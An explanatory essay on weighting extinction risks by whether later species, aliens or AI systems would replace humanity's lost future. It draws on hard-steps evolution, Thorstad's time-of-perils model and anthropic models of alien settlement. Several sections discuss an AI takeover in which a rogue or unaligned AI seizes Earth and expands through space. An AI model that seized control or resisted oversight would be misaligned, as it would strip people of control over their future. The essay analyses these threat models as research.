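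The economist Robin Hanson extended the analysis by showing that hard steps tend to be about evenly spaced on successful planets, even if some are much harder than others. In 2021 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the dates of major transitions on Earth and concluded that the expected waits for such transitions probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

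That would make intelligent life rare in the universe, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence would return to Earth. Lists of hard steps often include the origin of complex cells and of multicellular life, according to the astrophysicist Adam Frank in Big Think. Neither a pandemic that killed only humans nor Harling's asteroid would undo either step. Whether intelligence evolves again depends on the steps between the surviving animals and a technological species.

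Those later steps could have been hard too. MacAskill objects that the argument for quick re-evolution ignores unidentified evolutionary bottlenecks. Grilo's critic offered a possible example. If sexual selection drove the growth of human intelligence, that growth may have been an accident that would never recur. Grilo replied that little data exists to test such theories, so he gives more weight to how long the transition took. The selection effect weakens that reply, because a lucky species would also see a short transition.

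In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose instead that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that the Earth's environment was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the organisms that came before them, that new environments opened one after another, and that humans evolved fairly quickly once conditions allowed. Humans would then have evolved "on time", rather than early or late. A step that happened only once need not have been improbable, because the first lineage to take it may have kept competitors out.

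Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* says that if humans died out, another intelligent species could readily emerge. The conditions that humans needed would already be in place, which supports a short wait. But the paper it covers is a qualitative review and gives no value for τ. The paper's lead author, Dan Mills, says only that hard steps "may not actually exist". Astronomers could test the idea by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. According to Centauri Dreams, if there are no hard steps, they should find the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had, from the early Archean type to the oxygen-rich present.

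Someone who is unsure which account is right should average the chances that no intelligent species returns, weighting each by the probability of its account. With 500 million years left, suppose there's a 90% chance that τ is 132 million years and a 10% chance that a hard step makes it 10 billion. The average is then 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 95% = 11.6%, five times as high as with the shorter wait alone. If the two accounts are equally likely, it is 49%. This average depends far more on the probability given to a hard step than on whether the short wait is 66 million or 132 million years.

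A commenter on Harling's post noted that if intelligence evolves easily, people may also find it easier to build. Evidence that intelligence would easily re-evolve would then raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, as well as lower the multipliers for catastrophes that spare other animals.

An intelligent species would also have to leave the planet. Grilo's critic argued that a species that evolved tens of millions of years from now would still lack many of the resources humans used. Fossil fuels built up over the whole period of complex life, which is about half over, so at best the same amount could form again. Fissile materials would never recover. Grilo considered these good points but gave them little weight, because he thought a catastrophe severe enough to make them relevant was very unlikely. But the probability of the catastrophe is irrelevant to a multiplier, which is calculated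 as if the catastrophe had already happened.

### What the delay would cost

A wait of 100 million years would lose little of the future's value if most of that value lies in other galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Light leaving today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, about three of them pass permanently out of reach every year, which is about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

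| Delay before departure | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only 55 galaxies, the Milky Way and its neighbours |

The percentages are about the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Slower ships can reach fewer galaxies in total, but a delay reduces that number by nearly the same fraction. The figures depend on dark energy continuing to accelerate the expansion of the universe, which is the standard view but not certain.

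For delays of up to a billion years, the duration share is therefore roughly 1 − (delay / 5 billion years), which gives 0.98 for a delay of 100 million years and 0.9 for 500 million. Nikola's figure of 0.995 for a delay of 500 million years was based only on the years left and left out the galaxies lost. Using 0.9 instead raises the multiplier for human-only extinction from 0.30 to 0.37.

Harling asked how to include the delay, and duration shares do this. His delays of 1 million years for the pathogen and 100 million for the asteroid give shares of 0.9998 and 0.98. Including them changes the ratio between the two scores only from 73.7 to 73.6.

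A small delay matters more when the successor would replace almost all the lost value. With τ at 132 million years and T at 500 million, the chance that another intelligent species evolves is 97.7%. When one does, it takes about 120 million years on average, so d is about 0.976. If we ignore other obstacles and set q at 1, x = 0.977 × 0.976 = 0.954 and m = 0.046. Without the delay, m would be 0.023, so losing only 2.4% of the reachable galaxies to the delay doubles the multiplier.

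The delay also matters more if nobody ever leaves the Earth, because the future is then limited by how long the planet stays habitable. A species that arrives after 132 million years would have 87% of that time left if the total is a billion years, and 74% if it is 500 million.

All of Ord's percentages assume that the space would otherwise stay empty, which is false if alien civilisations settle it first.

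### How long humanity would last

Even at the speed of light, a civilisation would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within its range, so it could benefit from most of them only if it survived that long. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) examines what happens if survival is much less secure. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

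Call the risk per century h. Humanity reaches the end of this century with probability 1 − h. If it does, it gains v and faces exactly the same prospects as before. The value of the future, V, therefore satisfies

V = (1 − h) × (v + V)

which gives

V = v × (1 − h) / h

If the existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as a single century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

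Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity is certain to gain v and then face the same prospects, so the future is worth v + V. The gain is

(v + V) − V = v

which is exactly one century's value, whatever the risk. At 20% the future rises from 4 centuries to 5, and at 0.1% it rises from 999 to 1,000. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains f × v.

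Thorstad uses this result to argue against the common belief that a high risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable. In the simple model, halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. A high risk makes this century's danger more urgent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards even if it survives this century. An absolute reduction of a given size is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 0.5 centuries if it is 0.2%.

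He then relaxes the assumptions. In one case, each century is worth more than the last, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times the first. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth then gains half the present century's value if the risk is 20%, and 50 times the present century's value if it is 0.2%. If every century is instead worth the same, even a permanent 10% cut in a 20% risk gains only five ninths of a century's value.

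Those who expect both high risk now and a vast future usually believe in a "time of perils". On this view, risk is high while humanity learns to control dangerous new technologies and then falls to a low level for good. If the perilous period lasts N centuries, Thorstad shows that removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − h)ᴺ] + f × h × (1 − h)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The first term is the gain during the perilous period and cannot exceed v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe period, whose value is V_safe.

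The value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% afterwards, so that V_safe is 999v. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains an expected 20 centuries if the danger ends after this century and about 8 if it lasts five centuries. If it lasts twenty, the gain is only 0.4, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other dangerous centuries.

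Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to another of his papers, shows how low the risk after the time of perils would have to be. Even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years would leave only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years.

Space settlement is one reason to expect the risk to fall. Ord argues that independent settlements around many stars would make a civilisation much harder to destroy, just as a species is harder to destroy than a single organism. But he notes that wars and ideologies could spread between settlements as long as travel between galaxies remains possible, so the risks to each settlement would not be fully independent.

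A time of perils can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. If there's a 10% chance that the danger lasts five centuries and then falls as in the example, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 0.9 centuries in expectation, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay constant. Thorstad's argument therefore greatly weakens the case for reducing extinction risk only if a short time of perils is very unlikely.

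In *How bad would human extinction be?*, Arvo Muñoz Morán (2023) extends the model for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He combines different paths of risk and value into 20 scenarios and counts in years instead of centuries. In some scenarios the risk falls steadily, and in others humanity passes through several dangerous periods, or "Great Filters". The time of perils is the case with one filter. Reducing risk has finite value in all 20 scenarios, but enormous value in only some. Rethink Priorities concludes that whether reducing risk has astronomical value depends on which scenarios people believe and how they combine them.

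Muñoz Morán also varies how long a reduction in risk lasts. His technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives an example in which the annual risk is 0.2229% for a century (about a 20% chance of extinction over the century) and 0.01% afterwards. The example assumes that the universe lasts 10,000 years, that every year is worth the same, and that an action halves the risk for the first five years. The action then gains about 29 years' worth of value. If the annual risk stayed at 0.2229%, the same action would gain only about 2.5 years' worth.

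### When background risk changes the order

Background risk affects the value of preventing extinction, but doesn't by itself affect which extinction risk ranks first. Each score is a fraction of the baseline future's value, so if that future lasts 4 centuries instead of 999, the losses from a pandemic and an asteroid shrink by the same factor. Muñoz Morán also keeps the assumption that nothing of value follows extinction, so every extinction in his model has a multiplier of 1.

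Counting successors can change the ranking if they would be safer or less safe than humanity. In the constant-risk model, a successor's duration share, d, is its expected lifetime divided by humanity's. A late start doesn't lower d in this model as long as the planet is still habitable, because the successor's expected lifetime doesn't depend on when it begins. If the successor faces the same risk per century as humanity would have, d is 1 whether that risk is high or low.

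Suppose humanity's background risk is 1% per century, which gives an expected future of 99 centuries. A pandemic has a 2% probability and would kill everyone, but there is a 50% chance that another species would evolve and create as much value per century. A second catastrophe has a 1.2% probability and would leave no successor, so its score is 1.2%. To avoid counting the same danger twice, r is only the chance that the new species evolves, and the chance that it later dies out affects only d.

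| New species' risk per century | Expected centuries | d | Pandemic's multiplier | Pandemic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 2.01 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.5% |

The pandemic ranks second if the new species is as safe as humanity, and first if the species faces twice the risk. The order changes at a risk of about 1.25% per century, only slightly higher than humanity's.

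There is little evidence about which side of that line a later species would fall on. It would probably discover the same dangerous technologies, and a shortage of fuel and metals could keep it in a perilous period for longer. But it might learn from humanity's mistakes. A commenter on Harling's post proposed storing information on the Moon for the next civilisation, which could include a warning about what killed humanity.

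A permanent tyranny could be less likely than humanity to end in any given century, and it would be worse because it would last longer. If its risk of ending were 0.1% per century, it would last an expected 999 centuries, about ten times humanity's 99. Even if each century of tyranny contained only a tenth as much disvalue as a baseline century contains value, the tyranny's replacement share would be about −1 and its multiplier about 2.

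## Whether civilisations from elsewhere would use the space humanity leaves

Even if intelligence never evolved on Earth again, aliens might eventually settle the planets and galaxies that humanity would have settled. Nikola's multiplier of 0.90 for a catastrophe that kills all life on Earth took this into account, but was based on a guess that aliens would arrive after 50 billion years. Several researchers have tried to replace such guesses with models of how common expanding civilisations are. In some of their results aliens would use almost everything humanity left, and in others humanity is probably alone. They disagree mainly because they draw different conclusions from the fact that humans exist.

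### Which catastrophes leave the region open

A 2019 forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, argues that the possibility of alien settlement should change the ranking of risks. If a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster killed everyone, aliens could still settle the Earth's surroundings later, but a rogue AI would probably keep the region's resources for itself.

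The post's author gave a simplified example in which there is one advanced civilisation for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its own 100 galaxies and those of its neighbours. A rogue AI that took over the Earth would probably take humanity's 100 galaxies too, turn them into something worthless and keep the neighbours out. After a nanotechnology disaster, a neighbouring civilisation could do something valuable with those galaxies. The author therefore wanted people to put more effort into preventing catastrophes that would also keep aliens out.

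A commenter agreed with the reasoning but thought that many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens. In the classic scenario, a single superintelligent system kills everyone and then expands through space to gain resources. Paul Christiano and the researcher Eric Drexler have described other ways AI could go wrong, and the commenter was unsure whether those would obstruct aliens. Nobody has built an AI system that could cause such a catastrophe, so the commenter would not put more than 90% probability on any particular feature of the aftermath. Even an expanding AI might meet a stronger alien civilisation, or trade with one.

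If a fraction e of AI catastrophes produce a worthless AI that takes the whole region, and the rest leave it as open as a pandemic would, then

m for AI = e × 1 + (1 − e) × m for extinction

The size of the gap between the two risks depends on e and on how much of the region aliens would actually use.

### How common expanding civilisations are

In 2019 Lukas Finnveden built a model to estimate how much of the space humanity could settle would go to aliens if humanity didn't settle it. The model's main unknown is f, the chance that an Earth-like planet produces a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. This is the product of three fractions: the share of Earth-like planets on which life arises, the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the share of intelligent civilisations that send probes to other galaxies.

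The first fraction is by far the least certain. Finnveden spread his estimate over hundreds of orders of magnitude and centred it on life arising once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. He chose this pessimistic starting point to show that the later steps would overwhelm it.

He then used the fact that no alien civilisation has reached the Milky Way. From the history of star formation, he estimated how many Earth-like planets had formed at each date. He assumed that a civilisation typically needs about 4.5 billion years to appear, as on Earth, and that its probes travel at 80% of the speed of light. On these assumptions, there are N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets from which a civilisation could have reached us by now. The probability that none did is

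(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If f were 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 1 in 36 million, so f is almost certainly lower. But the evidence barely distinguishes 10⁻²⁰ from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because an empty galaxy is what both values predict.

The next step comes from anthropics, the study of what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who might have existed. This makes a possible world with ten times as many observers in our position ten times as likely as it would otherwise be.

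For example, suppose civilisations arise either once per 10²⁰ stars or once per 10³⁰ stars, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. A large enough universe contains civilisations like ours in both cases, but 10 billion times as many under the first hypothesis. The self-indication assumption therefore makes the first hypothesis 10 billion times as likely as the second.

Anthropic decision theory, developed by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, changes how much each possible world counts in a decision, not how probable it is. In a large enough universe, exact copies of a person face the same decision and make the same choice, so the person in effect decides for all of them. If civilisations are 10 billion times as common, the decision affects 10 billion times as many copies. Someone who wants the greatest total value will then act as if they accepted the self-indication assumption.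 Finnveden prefers this theory, and he reads the results as showing which worlds people should base decisions on, rather than how likely aliens are.

Counting observers favours high values of f, but the empty galaxy rules out the highest. The table combines both effects using Finnveden's value of N.

| f | Chance that nobody has reached us | Relative number of civilisations like ours | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
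| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00000003 | 1,000 | 0.00003 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.18 | 100 | 18 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.84 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The product is highest when f = 1/N, which is about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's full calculation gives a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. When he recentred his estimate for life from once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to once per planet, the median rose only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

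Finnveden assumed that at least 1 in 10,000 intelligent civilisations spreads between galaxies. This excludes universes in which civilisations are common but almost none spread, which the self-indication assumption strongly favours because they contain the most people who see an empty sky. If almost no civilisations can spread between galaxies, humans almost certainly can't either, and their choices have little effect on the long-term future.

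### Who would reach each galaxy first

Finnveden then simulated how civilisations spread. He scattered about 100,000 points through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years and ran the simulation from the Big Bang until the universe was about 60 billion years old. At each step, every unclaimed point had a small chance, set by f, of producing a civilisation, which expanded at 80% of the speed of light. The first civilisation to reach a point kept it. Finnveden compared the times at which these civilisations reached the points with the times at which probes leaving the Earth now would arrive.

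At the median value of f, probes from Earth arrive first at only 0.5% of the space they can reach, and aliens would eventually take almost all of that 0.5% if humanity didn't. At lower values of f, humanity reaches much more of it first. Averaged over all values, humanity gets to about 5% of the reachable universe first. Without humanity, aliens would take 64% of that space and the other 36% would stay empty. The multipliers below use these shares, which come from Finnveden's detailed results, though his summary gives roughly 70% and 30%.

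The 64% is fairly stable within the model. It falls to 49% if planets formed early and civilisations develop quickly, and rises to 81% if planets formed late and civilisations develop slowly. It is 51% if probes can't regain speed on the way. Finnveden told a commenter that he would trust a range of 30% to 95%, and that his main doubt was whether travel between galaxies is possible.

### From displaced space to a multiplier

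Finnveden also gave a formula for the value of humanity's survival. He used q for the share of humanity's space that aliens would otherwise have taken. Since q here already means the quality ratio, u replaces his q in the formula:

value = s × p × (v − u × a)

In this formula, s is the amount of space humanity would get, p is the probability that humanity survives to claim it, v is the value humanity creates per unit of space, and a is the value aliens create per unit. Humanity's survival adds v for each unit, but it also removes a for each unit in the share u that aliens would otherwise have used.

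Dividing the part in brackets by v gives the multiplier for extinction. The ratio a/v is the quality ratio q, and u takes the place of r × d, because it is the expected share of the baseline's resources that the successors would use. With u = 0.64,

m = 1 − 0.64 × q

| Value of alien civilisations, relative to humanity's | q | m for extinction | Worthless expanding AI (m = 1) ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
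| Equal | 1 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| As harmful as humanity is good | −1 | 1.64 | 0.6 |

The first row explains the claim, in a comment on the 2019 forum post, that preventing such a takeover is "~3x as good" as preventing extinction. The commenter assumed that aliens are as valuable as humans and that the AI's future is worth nothing. The ratio is 3.3 using Finnveden's rounded 30% and 2.8 using 36%. With the 36% figure, extinction would have to be at least 2.8 times as likely as the takeover to rank first.

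Relaxing either assumption quickly shrinks this advantage. If half of AI catastrophes produce an expanding AI, their average multiplier is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68, and the ratio falls to 1.9. If aliens are also half as valuable as humans, the multipliers are 0.84 and 0.68 and the ratio is 1.2. When q is negative, the order reverses because a worthless AI would do some good by keeping harmful aliens out.

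Humanity gets only 5% of the reachable universe, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it shrinks every loss by the same factor, as a shorter future would. Aliens create the same value in the other 95% whether or not humanity survives.

A later species on Earth would reduce the multiplier for extinction further. If such a species had a 50% chance of settling the same space, and all civilisations were equally valuable, the unreplaced share, and therefore m, would be 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. This calculation leaves out the delay before the species settled space, during which aliens could claim more of it.

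### What aliens would do with the space

The simulation estimates who gets the galaxies but not q. According to the 2019 post, alien values would probably overlap somewhat with human ones. Humans value fun and learning because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and evolution may have given aliens similar values for the same reason.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* gives arguments for and against expecting a human-descended civilisation to be more valuable than an alien one. If there are no moral truths for everyone to discover, humanity's descendants are more likely than aliens to pursue what humans care about. Humans may also be unusually compassionate. On the other side, Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post quotes, points to factory farming, genocide and a capacity for planned aggression that is unusual among primates. Maxime Riché, who wrote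 the post, starts from the principle of mediocrity. He assumes that, without specific evidence, humanity's civilisation would be about as valuable as the average one, which makes q about 1.

Mediocrity is a reasonable starting point for someone who thinks that moral questions have answers any intelligent species could find. But someone who measures value by human preferences has evidence that humans are not average, because human descendants are the most likely to share those preferences. That person should set q below 1, although nobody has a good way to say how far below.

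The settlers might also be AI systems that destroyed the species that built them, and these could expand as fast as any other civilisation. This possibility lowers q only if AI takeovers are more common among alien civilisations than they would be among humans, because the baseline for a pandemic already includes the chance that humanity later loses control of its own AI.

One commenter on the 2019 post thought the argument might hold even if aliens' values were quite unlike ours. Under some decision theories, a person's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. If humans take care not to let a rogue AI seize resources that aliens could use, this is evidence that distant civilisations take similar care, including some whose neighbours share human values. This reasoning depends on a correlation that nobody can observe, so it supports only a modest adjustment to q.

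### Why humanity may be alone

Finnveden wrote his analysis in response to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which reached a very different conclusion. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars, which suggests that alien civilisations should be common, and the absence of any sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because people multiply single best guesses together.

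"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of 1 in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together, which makes civilisations extremely rare.

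Estimates of how many civilisations exist are very uncertain, especially because we know little about how life begins. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" represents this uncertainty with probability distributions and finds a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

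The lack of any sign of other civilisations raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The low figures are based only on the failure to find radio signals from nearby stars, while the high ones are based on the observation that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which is much stronger evidence if civilisations tend to spread.

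A 39% chance of being alone implies a replacement share far below 61%, because humanity would get much more space in an empty universe than in a crowded one. Suppose humanity has a 39% chance of being alone and getting the whole reachable universe. Otherwise it gets 5%, and equally valuable aliens would have used 64% of that 5% if humanity hadn't. The baseline is then 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.05 = 0.42 of the reachable universe, and aliens would replace 0.61 × 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.02. The replacement share x is therefore about 0.05, and the multiplier m is about 0.95. Even with a 10% chance of being alone, the multiplier is 0.80.

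Sandberg and colleagues counted only civilisations that exist now. Others could arise later, so the multiplier could be somewhat lower. But most of humanity's expected future still lies in the worlds where nobody else would use the space. Ord, one of the three authors, has said it is more likely than not that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect.

Finnveden's disagreement with Sandberg and colleagues comes almost entirely from the anthropic step. He took his distribution for the origin of life from their paper and made it more pessimistic. He still found that aliens would take most of humanity's space, because he gave more weight to worlds with more observers like us, which they did not do.

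### Expanding civilisations and human earliness

Another argument for aliens starts from when humans appeared. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, point out that 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. The hard-steps model then implies that most civilisations should appear far in the future, around these long-lived stars, so humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early.

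Hanson and colleagues use "grabby" civilisations to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. These civilisations expand quickly, last indefinitely, visibly change the space they control and prevent others from arising there. New civilisations must therefore arise before grabby ones fill the universe, and humans look early only in comparison with later civilisations that will never get the chance to exist.

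The model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth. Their middle value for the resulting power law is 6.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations arise, which they estimate by treating humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin.
- The speed of expansion, which they put at more than half the speed of light. Slow civilisations would be visible as huge patches in the sky. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see them coming.

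"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations, which expand rapidly through space, already control 40–50% of the universe and that humanity's descendants, if they expand, will meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If humanity doesn't expand, the aliens have to cover the whole distance and reach Earth after roughly twice as long. They eventually fill all of space in the model, so the share of humanity's lost value that they replace is close to the value of their civilisation relative to ours in the same space, apart from losses due to delay. If aliens are as valuable as humans, the multiplier for extinction is close to 0, and if they are half as valuable, it is about 0.5.

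The speed estimate assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that automated industry could spread through space without any obvious signature. If so, an empty-looking sky would show that conspicuous civilisations are rare but would be much weaker evidence against quiet ones. Hanson and colleagues accept that current observations can't determine the speed if the changes caused by expansion are subtle. Quiet expansion affects Finnveden's result less, because he relied only on nobody having reached the Milky Way. However, he too assumed that we would have noticed an arrival.

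### How much depends on anthropics

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook rebuilt Hanson's model and ran it under several anthropic assumptions. One was the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. This assumption favours worlds in which observers like us are typical, whereas the self-indication assumption favours worlds in which they are numerous.

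The table gives the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe, under Cook's middle set of starting assumptions and given that nobody has seen a grabby civilisation.

| Approach | Weight on being alone |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values the total | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling assumption, among civilisations like ours | 85% |
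| Anthropic decision theory, for someone who values the average | 89% |

The figures in the two decision-theory rows measure how far someone should act as if humanity were alone, and are not probabilities. They depend on whether that person cares about total or average well-being. Under different choices of the other starting assumptions, the figures in the last two rows range from 64% to 94%, while those in the first two stay almost unchanged.

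Cook's third row contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used the same self-sampling assumption and concluded that grabby civilisations are common. Cook thinks they may have made a mistake by switching reference classes. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing humanity with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but showed that humans are early by comparing humanity with all civilisations, including those around very long-lived stars.

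Humans aren't especially early if the comparison is only with Earth-like planets, because star formation is declining and most such planets will have had their chance to produce a civilisation within about 50 billion years. If the comparison is with all civilisations, the evidence favours few hard steps in evolution or planets that don't stay habitable for long, and either would make humanity's date less surprising. Under both comparisons, there is less need to invoke grabby aliens to explain that date.

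Astronomers could help to settle part of this by learning whether planets around red dwarfs, the longest-lived stars, can support complex life. If such planets are certainly habitable for very long periods, it is again puzzling that humans appeared so early. In one of Cook's tests of this case, the chance that we are alone was 59% under the self-sampling assumption. Under the self-indication assumption, we should expect many grabby civilisations whether or not red dwarfs are habitable.

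### The 84% estimate

In 2025 Riché estimated how much of humanity's potential space other civilisations would occupy if humanity never expanded. Finnveden's model gives 64%. Cook's model, which Riché considers the better guide, gives 84%, which he calculated by measuring areas on the published graphs.

Both figures depend on the assumption that people should count the effects of their exact copies' choices. Under causal decision theory, in its usual form, people should consider only what their own choice causes. Under evidential decision theory, they should also consider what that choice is evidence for, including what their copies do. The multipliers in the table follow from Riché's shares.

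| Model and approach | Share others would recover | m if q = 1 | m if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, self-indication assumption | 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Cook, counting exact copies | 84% | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Finnveden, counting exact copies | 64% | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Cook, ignoring copies | at most 50% | at least 0.50 | at least 0.75 |
| Finnveden, ignoring copies | at most 1% | at least 0.99 | about 1 |

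The last row is so extreme because of Finnveden's pessimistic starting point. He expected the anthropic step to overwhelm it, and without that step the starting point determines the answer.

If aliens are as valuable as humans, a worthless expanding AI is 10 times as important as extinction in the first row, 6 times as important in the second and about as important in the last. The quality ratio again matters most when successors would take nearly all the space humanity leaves.

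Riché also considered that stars would burn out before aliens reached them. He guessed that this would reduce the recovered value by about 6%, which lowers it from 84% to 79%. The multiplier then rises by about a third, from 0.16 to 0.21.

Riché argues that someone unsure whether to count copies should act almost entirely as if they count. If the universe is vast, there are so many copies that their combined effect is far larger than one person's, so even a modest credence in evidential decision theory settles the question. He concedes that this way of combining the theories isn't fully rigorous. Another drawback is that a small credence in any theory can determine the answer if the theory multiplies the stakes enough. Those who reject this reasoning can give substantial weight to humanity being alone. Most extinctions then keep a multiplier fairly close to 1, unless a later species on Earth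 would replace humanity.

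## How much a future run by AI systems would be worth

The estimate that preventing an AI takeover is three times as good as preventing extinction assumes that the AI's future would be worth nothing. If AI systems seized control of the Earth, they could soon use almost all the time and resources humanity would have had. Both r and d would then be close to 1, and the multiplier would be close to 1 − q, where q is the quality ratio.

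The value of the AI's future depends on four things: whether the AI would expand into space, whether it would be conscious or create conscious beings, whether its goals would overlap with what is valuable, and whether it would cause suffering. Researchers disagree about these, and their estimates of q range from almost 0 to about 1. All the estimates are guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who gave one of them, said he had spent about a day on the question. He thought the people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three working years on it in total.

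### Whether the AI would expand

Most of these researchers assume that AIs that replaced humans would expand into space, because more energy and matter help with almost any open-ended goal. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses this assumption to distinguish an AI catastrophe from an asteroid impact. An AI is unaligned if it doesn't try to do what the people it works for want. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to build a civilisation in space after humans are gone, so the alternative to a human civilisation is an AI civilisation rather than an empty universe.

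Some AI systems might have no such ambitions. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, lists drives that training on automated tasks could produce, including an urge to make progress minute by minute and an urge to avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. A system dominated by the second urge might never leave the Earth. It might last as long as humanity would have, but it would use only a tiny fraction of the available resources. The takeover's multiplier would then be close to 1 unless somebody else later used the space.

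Doubt about whether the AI would expand matters most to people who place a high value on AI successors. If the chance of expansion is 80% rather than 100%, the multiplier rises only from 0.75 to 0.80 when q is 0.25, but from 0.10 to 0.28 when q is 0.9.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

On many moral views, a universe in which nobody feels anything has no value. Barnett expects AI systems to be conscious whether or not they are aligned. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may be a common result of intelligence. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process it in the same way. AI systems that learn from human culture or act in the physical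 world would also face some of the pressures that made animals conscious.

In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that AI systems might feel pleasure and pain, but replied that evolution worked under constraints that AI designers don't face. An animal has to learn and think with the same brain at the same time, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. Today's AI systems learn mainly through gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal settings to improve its score. The score is never an input to the network's computation, so the network can't experience it as a reward. Shah put the chance that something like this explanation is right at about 20%, and called the number very made-up.

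Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is much more sceptical. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which he wrote with his colleague Rob Bensinger, describes a hypothetical time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe whenever the result isn't full of paperclips. The machine would eventually produce a universe full of paperclips, defended against anyone who wanted to stop it, without thinking. Steering the world towards a goal therefore doesn't require consciousness, which Soares believes is an accident of human evolution. He was 90% confident that fewer than 1% of a large, varied set of superintelligent AI systems would be conscious. He did not set out the theory of consciousness behind that figure, so it is hard to check.

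The thought experiment shows that powerful optimisation without consciousness is possible in principle. It provides little evidence about how often real AI systems would lack consciousness, because no real system works by resetting the universe.

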